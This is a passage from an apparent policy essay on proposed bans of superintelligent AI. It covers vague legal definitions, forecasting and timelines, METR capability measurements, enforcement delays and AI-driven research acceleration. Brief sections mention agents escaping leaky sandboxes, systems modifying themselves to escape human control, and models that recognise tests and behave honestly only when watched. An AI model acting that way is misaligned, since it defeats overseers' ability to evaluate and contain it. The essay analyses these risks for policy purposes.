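Dissolution also deters companies unevenly. For a company worth $500 billion, the same $10 million project would be too risky if the chance of dissolution were above 0.002%. The threat would hardly deter a start-up with no other product, which has almost nothing to lose except the project itself. This is roughly the reverse of the desired effect, since a cautious company with many products would give up a harmless sideline while the start-up went ahead with a dangerous project. The prison terms would partly correct this, because the start-up's founders have as much to lose from 20 years in prison as anyone else.

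A vague definition could discourage ordinary AI work even though the chance of prosecution might be very small. Prosecutors have limited time and tend to avoid cases they may lose, so an ordinary software company could reasonably decide that it would not be prosecuted. But this chilling effect depends on what developers and their lawyers believe, and a lawyer's job includes warning clients about unlikely risks.

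Even a large chilling effect might be worth accepting. Suppose 100 companies each have a project worth $50 million to the public, and one of the projects is dangerous, but nobody can tell which. If a vague law scares off all 100 companies, the public loses $4.95 billion from the 99 harmless projects. Someone who thinks the dangerous project has even a small chance of killing everyone will accept that loss, while ITIF, which regards such dangers as speculative, will not. Both should still prefer a clearer law that stops only the dangerous project, if such a law is possible.

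Advance rulings would also help. If a company could describe a project to the new department and get a binding answer, p would fall to nearly zero for approved projects. The Act already requires companies that build advanced AI to submit their plans before development. That requirement could serve the same purpose if approval also protected a company from prosecution over precursor traits.

### What earlier restrictions did to research

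No country has banned superintelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from biology. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause stopped about 20 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health, which later let roughly half continue. Several of these aimed to develop mice that could catch MERS, because scientists needed such mice to test vaccines and treatments.

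This is good evidence that a hastily written definition can cover work that its drafters want done. It is weaker evidence of a chilling effect, because the NIH told these laboratories to stop and nobody counted the scientists who never applied for a grant. The mistake was also fairly easy to correct, because the NIH could exempt a project by letter. Under a criminal ban, a project would need an exemption written into the law or a prosecutor who chose not to bring charges.

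Economists have measured the effect of another restriction more carefully. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that Americans then published 35% to 40% less of this research than they would have without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the later recovery came mainly from elite universities and from Americans working with foreign partners.

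Bush's rule was quite clear, since everybody knew the cut-off date, so the study can't show how much harm vagueness does. Private funding also remained legal, which made the rule much milder than a ban. The study does suggest that even a restriction this mild can substantially reduce research for a few years, and that well-resourced institutions adapt sooner than others.

Neither of these restrictions threatened anyone with prison, but after the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress made it a crime to possess certain dangerous pathogens without registering. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research*, by Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010), examined research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. The numbers of papers and researchers went up, helped by a great deal of new government money, but each paper required two to five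 times as much funding as before.

So criminal penalties did not drive everyone out of that field, though they probably helped make it less efficient. The government published a list of the regulated pathogens, so a scientist who stored anthrax knew that the law applied. A researcher whose model might "deceive humans" would be much less sure whether a ban covered their work.

### What a court would make of it

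American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to enforce it as they please. Judges derive this rule, called the void-for-vagueness doctrine, from the constitutional right to due process.

The Supreme Court applied the vagueness doctrine in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Congress had lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that carried "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was, regardless of what the defendant had done. The Court found this too uncertain, but added that laws may use terms such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to a defendant's real conduct.

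A court following *Johnson* would probably object most to "could lead to" if the government used those words to prosecute someone over a trait outside the list of six. The jury would have to imagine a future system and guess whether the defendant's model was a step towards it. The listed traits are less open to this objection because witnesses can test whether a real model hacks computers or helps design a weapon. The compute threshold doesn't have this problem.

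Supporters of the Act can also point out that many valid laws have unclear boundaries. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the argument that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. American drug law, for example, has covered chemicals "substantially similar" to banned drugs since 1986, and chemists regularly disagree in court about what is similar enough. People convicted under it can face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as under the Act.

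The Supreme Court did not strike down that law in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), but it required prosecutors to prove that defendants knew they were dealing with a controlled substance or knew the features that made it one. The Court said this requirement eased worries about vagueness. The Act would punish recklessness, which is easier to prove than knowledge. Yampolskiy's argument therefore shows that Congress can leave a category to experts, but people who might go to prison need more protection than the Act seems to give them.

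Even a successful challenge would come late for many developers. A company might wait years for a ruling, and by then it could have dropped the project or moved it abroad.

### Listing the harms instead

Tegmark wanted the law to list the harms that society won't accept rather than define superintelligence. A company would have to satisfy independent experts that its system would not cause any of these harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government.

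Tegmark compared this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A law against medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would not cover a drug that damaged their kidneys. Drug regulators instead require companies to look for every side effect and weigh them against the benefits. Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, and very few were American because the US regulator had refused to approve it, which supports his argument better than the figure he gave.

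Ball doubted that such a regulator would stay within its limits. AI is so general that the regulator would need either very broad or very narrow authority, and he didn't expect democratic politics to keep it narrow. He predicted that it would end up with rules such as a requirement that a model "cannot result in job loss". Businesses and professions threatened by AI would then use the regulator to block competition that benefits everyone else.

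This has precedent in many American states, which require a new hospital to prove that the area needs it. Existing hospitals often use the procedure to oppose a competitor. But the US drug regulator does not reject a medicine because it would put surgeons out of work, and Congress could likewise limit an AI regulator to a short list of catastrophic harms. A later Congress could lengthen the list, as Ball fears, but it could also pass a law about job losses even if no such regulator existed.

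Tegmark's proposal also still needs some definition, because somebody must decide which systems require approval. His test, whether "plausible experts" think a system could cause harm, is at least as vague as anything in the Act. But a wrong guess would hurt a company less under his proposal. A company that applies unnecessarily loses some time and money, and one that applies and fails can improve the system and try again. In the chilling model, F is far smaller, so developers can tolerate much more doubt about p. They would still have to prove that a very general system is safe, which may be harder than defining it.

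The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced that September by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, similarly reduces the penalty for uncertainty. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes the bill's main concern as systems that can operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A system would need all of these traits to fit this description, whereas a single precursor trait is enough under Sanders and Casar's Act. A borderline system would also lead to an evaluation rather than a criminal trial.

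### A narrower ban

Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would leave out most of the precursor traits and ban only recursive self-improvement, which he would still have to define. Schlangen notes that the Act uses the phrase once and doesn't define it. When an interviewer asked how the new ban would work, Casar pointed back to the Act.

AISI says that the term often means the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. This would be a much clearer trigger than "greatly accelerate", and it would not cover current research, because people still choose the priorities. But it would be easy to avoid, because a company could let AI do almost everything and employ one person to approve the results each morning. The British bill tries to close this gap by covering research with little human direction, but a court would then have to decide how little direction brings research under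 the law.

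## Whether it is too early to ban superintelligence

Even a well-drafted ban could come too soon. People who raise this objection usually mean one of three things: that superintelligence is impossible or too ill-defined to legislate about, that it is possible but distant, or that it may be near but good rules have to be based on experience. Each claim needs different evidence, and the same person often switches between them.

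### The sceptics in 2026

Hardly any prominent sceptic says that superintelligence is impossible. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, comes closest. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Jordan would not call the idea absurd but called superintelligence "a science-fiction term", harmless as private speculation but very harmful once it dominates public debate. This objection is to the term and its influence, and it gives no reason why a machine could not outperform people at everything.

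Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, used similar language in September 2026, calling warnings of human extinction from AI "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He was talking about how dangerous AI is rather than when the danger might arrive. In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. With 8 billion people alive, that averages 800 deaths in a hundred years, and no government would pass a sweeping law to prevent them.

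Dean Ball is also usually considered a sceptic, but in his debate with Max Tegmark he put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. If such a takeover killed everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000, a thousand times Ng's figure. Someone could share Ball's optimism and still support a precaution that sacrifices little.

Yann LeCun, who formerly led Meta's AI research, has a more definite reason to think superintelligence is far off. He believes that large language models, which learn mainly from text, can't reach human-level intelligence. At Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026), he said they can pass the bar exam and write code but don't deal with the real world, which is why nobody has a domestic robot. In a talk covered by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS". He thinks AI needs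 a "world model", learned from video and other data as well as text, that predicts the results of an action. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when someone asked him at a summit in India whether superintelligence was near, he replied "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime.

LeCun's argument applies to only one method, but a ban would cover all of them. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative based on world models. If he is right about world models and the company does well, superintelligence could come sooner than he expects.

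By October LeCun was talking less about timelines and more about danger. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them) were leaky and badly designed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Their category of "normal" technologies includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions learn to use it, and that it is a mistake to picture it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

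In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that this view still held, unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). His best evidence is software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but these companies still need engineers and release products only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that somebody can specify, leaving people the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

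This is good evidence that AI's effects on the economy will be gradual. It is weaker evidence about when superintelligence will exist, because a laboratory could build it while most hospitals were still learning to use the previous year's models, and the proposed bans forbid building it. Narayanan also makes an exception for closed loops in which AI improves itself without people. He wrote this autumn that they are arguably a better target for regulation than superintelligence. He hasn't endorsed a ban, but this position is surprisingly close to the narrower bill that Casar has proposed.

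### What distance does to the case for a ban

A legislature can ban superintelligence now or leave the decision to a later one. Acting now pays when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that superintelligence arrives before a later law could stop it, H is the harm that an early ban would avert if it did, and C is the cost of the ban in the meantime. H is an average, which already allows for the chance that superintelligence turns out well and the chance that the ban fails. Ng is mainly arguing that H is small. LeCun used to argue mainly that p is small and now argues both.

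The further off superintelligence is, the lower both p and C are. A narrow ban forbids only projects that might really produce superintelligence, so it stops nothing until some company is ready to begin one. If superintelligence is far off, that probably won't happen before a later legislature has had a chance to reconsider the ban. The following invented figures show how the two sides move together.

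| | Superintelligence is near | Superintelligence is distant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it arrives before a later law (p) | 20% | 1% |
| Expected harm averted, if H is $10 trillion | $2 trillion | $100 billion |
| Chance that a narrow ban stops a project by then | 40% | 2% |
| Expected cost, if stopping a project loses $1 trillion | $400 billion | $20 billion |

In both columns, the ban prevents five times as much loss as it causes. The decision matters less when superintelligence is further away, but the ban is still the better choice. If superintelligence is impossible, both amounts are zero, just as a law against perpetual-motion machines would achieve nothing and put no engineers out of work.

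The answer changes if the ban also has an immediate cost. Suppose its definition is broad enough to stop $150 billion worth of ordinary AI work, however far off superintelligence is. If superintelligence is near, the total cost rises to $550 billion, still well below the $2 trillion of harm averted. If it is distant, the total is $170 billion, which is more than the $100 billion averted. So "too early" is a good objection only to a ban with substantial immediate costs.

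The blog thezvi made much the same point about the Statement. The Statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own view any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during that time. Sriram Krishnan doubted that even human-level AI was coming soon, which is consistent with his "Stop AI" complaint only if the ban would reach far beyond superintelligence.

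The Act does reach that far, since its pause would begin immediately and, as Schlangen argued in Reason, its list of precursor traits seems to cover AI already in use. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is 30 years away has good reason to object to those parts, but little reason to object to a ban that applies only to superintelligence, except perhaps that passing it would use up political effort.

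In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, was mainly concerned with political effort. He pointed out that governments have limited attention and have to choose what to focus on. That year the White House negotiated voluntary commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies promised little about the reliability of products they were already selling. Sam Altman likewise told Congress that his proposed licences were not meant to cover the capabilities of existing models.

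This was a real drawback in 2023, when companies could easily use talk of future systems to avoid questions about existing ones. It is less of a worry with the Act, whose sponsors cite harms that current models have already caused. O'Shaughnessy was also open to changing course if evidence emerged that superintelligence was more than science fiction, and there is now much more evidence to consider.

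Another difficulty with waiting is that laws take time to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. If a legislature that slow began work only when everybody agreed that superintelligence was a year away, the law would arrive more than two years late. Legislatures can move faster after a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. But people frightened by a recent disaster are unlikely to write the careful definitions that critics of the Act want.

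### How earlier forecasts turned out

Whether p is small depends on forecasts, and recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers included a question about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

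Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, also checked his own predictions. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his panel, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worse. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, recounts that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI did so in July 2025.

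These examples come from people who think progress is fast, and they cover a period of fast progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an older set of expert predictions and found that six milestones had come earlier than the experts expected and six later. Even in Todd's period, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI performs in tests but judged its wider effects about right, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

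Forecasts of superintelligence itself are much less stable. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Around the start of 2026, many forecasters were moving their dates later because AI's abilities were so uneven, according to a risk expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo's group also moved its date for superintelligence, to closer to 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*.

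In November the same group went back to expecting faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed down. The main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%.

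One group moved its date by about six years and back again within a year, which shows that it doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive, and nobody else does either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he also argues that dismissing the chance of superintelligence in 2027 is a clear mistake. When Ball and Tegmark debated in late 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the first human-level AI at 2033. Gizmodo reported that a broader panel of computer scientists, economists and industry professionals gave the technology leaders' rapid timetable a 23% chance.

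But 23% is a large number to put into the inequality. It is an alarming chance for someone deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe, even if it would reassure someone deciding whether to sell shares in an AI company. The panel's scenario differs somewhat from superintelligence, and superintelligence needn't be catastrophic, so the true p × H may be much smaller. Still, uncertainty about the date doesn't favour waiting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people would put some time into planning if there were a similar chance of another giant pandemic by 2030.

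### What the results of 2026 measure

AI's results this year are strong evidence that its progress has not stalled. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests whether AI agents can do freelance projects that clients paid people to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%.

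In October 2025 the best agent failed about 39 times for every success. Now it fails about 1.4 times for every success, which is a score of 41.3%. If the odds improved by the same factor again over the next year or so, the score would reach about 95%. That may not happen, because the remaining projects may be the hardest, but a sceptic would need a reason to expect progress to stop at the current score.

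Even a score of 95% would fall well short of superintelligence. Each project compares the AI's work with that of one professional, not the best person in the world. The projects are also limited to remote work with a clear brief and a finished product, such as a design or an analysis. They don't test whether an AI could run a company for a decade, persuade a hostile parliament or notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing.

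The mathematical results are different because AI outperformed everyone, solving problems that many of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. These results also weaken the old argument that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, and had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

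Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however. A computer can often check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Diplomats and chief executives get only a few attempts, and may not find out for years whether a decision was right. Excelling at proofs meets only a small part of the Statement's definition of superintelligence.

In the debate recorded by Shapira, Tegmark said that he and his colleagues had scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to general human-level AI and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the largest gaps. Both models are now old, and the last part of the distance may be harder than the first. The lack of domestic robots, which LeCun points to, is probably less relevant, because the definition covers cognitive tasks and a machine could outwit everyone without being able to do housework.

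Some of the abilities that experts expected to take decades have already arrived, which makes it hard to defend a confident claim that superintelligence is decades away. The evidence doesn't show that it is near, either. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams separates the direction in which AI is heading from its speed (Williams, 2026), and a sceptic can still reasonably doubt the speed. But the case for a ban requires only a reasonable chance that superintelligence will arrive before a later law could, and few sceptics have argued that this chance is negligible.

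### Learning from experience

Ball's argument for waiting applies however close superintelligence is. He told Tegmark that Americans normally build a technology first and discover its uses and harms in practice. Courts make companies pay for the early harms. Engineers and companies gradually agree on standards, governments write the best of these into law, and international bodies eventually adopt them. In his view, regulators who set standards before anyone has much experience tend to write unrealistic and burdensome rules.

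Early rules can also be hard to remove. Ball's example was the US drug regulator, which requires companies to test a medicine on a large population and measure its average effect. That made sense when scientists thought of a cancer as one disease, but it works badly for treatments tailored to a single patient. An industry now runs the large trials and has an interest in keeping them. A law written in 2026 might similarly keep a mistaken definition of dangerous AI in place for decades.

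Waiting should also improve the definition of superintelligence. Ball borrowed a comparison from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a driver setting out for Chicago needs only the name of the city, but near the end of the trip needs the street and house number. The word "superintelligence" was precise enough when it described a distant idea. Legislators will need more exact terms, and they may find them only by studying systems that are close to superintelligent.

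Ball argued that people are also bad at predicting harm. He said that anyone who had seen today's AI tools five years earlier would have expected them to ruin elections and put all software engineers out of work, but society adapted. This is a fair point about harms that spread slowly enough for people to respond.

Tegmark accepted most of Ball's argument. Learning from mistakes worked for fire and for cars, where seat belts and speed limits came after many deaths. But he thinks it stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many. No country waits for a disaster before banning shops from selling hydrogen bombs, and Tegmark can't start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory just by promising to be careful. He puts superintelligence in the same category, but would apply Ball's method to tools such as self-driving cars.

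Ball also conceded that liability doesn't work well for the worst disasters, because even the largest company couldn't pay for a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage. If everyone died, there would be nobody left to sue or to pay. He answered that such an outcome is very unlikely, and that OpenAI or Google would not release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released their drug either if they had known what it would do.

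Ball expected general safety standards to develop over the next decade or longer. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, and Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." The delay doesn't matter much if Ball is right that superintelligence would probably be safe, but if he is wrong, the standards would come after the mistake they were supposed to prevent.

Learning from experience can work even for a very dangerous technology if smaller, similar failures come before the large one. The incidents of summer 2026, which killed nobody, may have been such failures. LeCun concludes from them that companies should build better sandboxes, which is surely worth doing. But in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

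Both are ways of learning from experience, so Ball's principle gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But building a sandbox that holds this year's agents may teach engineers little about containing a system that is better than they are at finding holes. Experience with weak systems is most useful for making rules about weak systems, so there is a good case for letting courts and standards handle ordinary AI, but a much weaker one for treating superintelligence the same way.

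### A weapon banned in advance

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies used it regularly. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna agreed to prohibit laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in 1986, with little success. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study what such weapons would do. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale and the US Army was developing another. The Pentagon came out against deliberately blinding lasers that September, and the Army soon cancelled its project.

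The ban on blinding lasers succeeded largely because armies gave up so little. They kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident, because the ban covers only weapons designed to blind. Soldiers were also the most likely victims, and the thought of thousands of young veterans coming home blind horrified governments that might otherwise have bought the weapon.

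This shows that rules don't always have to wait for harm. It also partly supports Ball, because the campaign began nine years early but states agreed on a text only when prototypes existed and everyone could see what they were banning. In the inequality, C was very small, so a modest expected harm was enough to justify the ban.

Superintelligence differs from blinding lasers in ways that make a ban both more valuable and harder to get. An army that broke the laser ban would do terrible but limited damage, and other countries could respond. No large company's future depended on blinding lasers, whereas investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. A definition based on purpose would also leave a large gap, because a company might build superintelligence while trying only to make a better research assistant. The British bill is meant to close that gap by punishing recklessness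 as well as intent, but this brings back some of the uncertainty that the laser ban avoided.

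## Whether a ban triggered at superintelligence would come too late

A ban that applies only once a system is superintelligent would come too late, because somebody would already have built what the ban was meant to prevent. This objection comes mostly from people who want stronger limits, and both bills partly address it. The Act also bans systems with precursor traits, and the British bill covers the deliberate pursuit of automated AI research. The objection therefore applies mainly to bans triggered only by superintelligence itself.

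The objection assumes that a superintelligent system could do serious harm before the authorities stopped it, and that they wouldn't foresee it. How plausible this is depends partly on how long they would take to act.

### From training to enforcement

Training a frontier model usually takes months, and its developer can't be sure what it will be able to do until somebody tests it. A system could become superintelligent partway through training without anyone noticing until the next round of tests.

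Developers then use new models internally before the public sees them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering in August, and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company adopted. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. An internal model can therefore do a great deal before outsiders know it exists.

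Measurement adds further delay. METR's standard evaluation takes at least one or two weeks per model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because test runs break down and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR doesn't test every model, and its list of recent models without results has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

A closer investigation takes longer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

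A legal finding that a model is superintelligent could take years. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. Judges can issue temporary orders within days when the danger is urgent, but the government would still need convincing evidence that the model was superintelligent.

Finally, officials would have to enforce the ruling. A trained model is a set of files, so they would need to find every copy. The British bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems that can overcome the authorities, so if the police waited until a system met that definition, they might be unable to seize it.

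### How far AI could advance in a year

METR's researchers measure progress with a "time horizon", which rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. They give an AI a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the AI's results, which has roughly the form

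p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the AI's time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the AI succeeds half the time. If b were 1, an AI with a 27-hour horizon would have a 90% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 10% chance of completing a 243-hour one.

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a delay of d months multiplies the horizon by 2^(d/3.6), so a 12-month delay would raise it roughly tenfold, from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

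The delays below are invented, but they show how a year could pass between a system crossing the legal line and anyone stopping it.

| Stage | Delay | Total so far | Rise in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of training | 1 month | 1 month | 1.2 times |
| Internal use before outside testing | 3 months | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Measurement | 2 months | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Legal finding | 5 months | 11 months | 8.3 times |
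| Enforcement | 1 month | 12 months | 10 times |

The rise describes the best AI available at each point, which may be a successor to the system that first crossed the line.

The doubling rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. With a 10% error in either direction, time horizons would grow between eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could put them off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

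A tenfold rise is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to compare how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps, the way the Celsius scale measures temperature.

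METR's tasks also mostly have clear answers, while much of the work that superintelligence would have to do better than people requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's tests of some tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A tenfold longer horizon on software tasks needn't mean anything close to a tenfold improvement in these abilities.

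The trend could also slow. Earlier in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated a similar tenfold annual rise and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

So we can't use the calculation to predict how powerful a superintelligent system would become during a year's delay, but we can use it to estimate how far below a dangerous level the trigger might need to be. If a horizon of 1,000 hours were dangerous and enforcement took a year, the trigger would have to be at about 100 hours. If enforcement took only three months, the trigger could be at about 560 hours, and the law would restrict fewer useful systems. Faster inspections and court orders can therefore partly substitute for an earlier trigger.

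### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement could leave less time to act, because each new model would help build the next one sooner. The period when a developer uses a model only internally would then be especially dangerous, since a model that no outsider had tested could help design its successor.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, describes the process as a loop in which a more capable AI does more and better research, which produces an even more capable AI. But in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that progress may slow if researchers can't get enough computing power for their experiments. He thinks fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop didn't keep speeding up.

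If the doubling time fell by half, to 1.8 months, a 12-month delay would contain 6.7 doublings, about a hundredfold rise. If instead the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the first year would contain about five doublings, a thirtyfold rise. That pattern would produce infinitely many doublings by month 18, which is impossible, so a shortage of computing power or some other limit would have to slow the process before then.

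Anthropic estimates that AI did 26% of the company's research in August with only high-level supervision, which gives some idea of how close such a loop is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company wanted to let the public and governments see its progress. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records from July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

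Anthropic describes the 26% as work that Claude "led". Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

The 26% figure is useful but fairly uncertain. Claude may overrate or underrate its own contribution, and a share of tasks doesn't show how important each task was. If people still make the few decisions that determine whether a new model succeeds, 26% overstates Claude's influence. The method is still better than the one in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) criticised that survey's sample size, questions and framing, and judged in May that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

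METR had much closer access for its study of Anthropic, which found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study in detail. Between August and October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's public report focuses on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

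METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic could also redact whatever it liked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's stated reason for removing it was that the information could help other developers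 speed up.

METR had better access than any court or legislature has had, so its estimate deserves a good deal of weight, but the public can't check it. Anthropic had reported in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, but a law triggered by a doubling of research speed could easily have missed it by several months.

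### Models that recognise tests

Models often recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results a less reliable trigger for a ban. A model that behaves honestly only when it suspects a test will pass a test for deception. PulseAugur reports that METR, in its review of an Anthropic risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the related concern that recognising tests could weaken assessments of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

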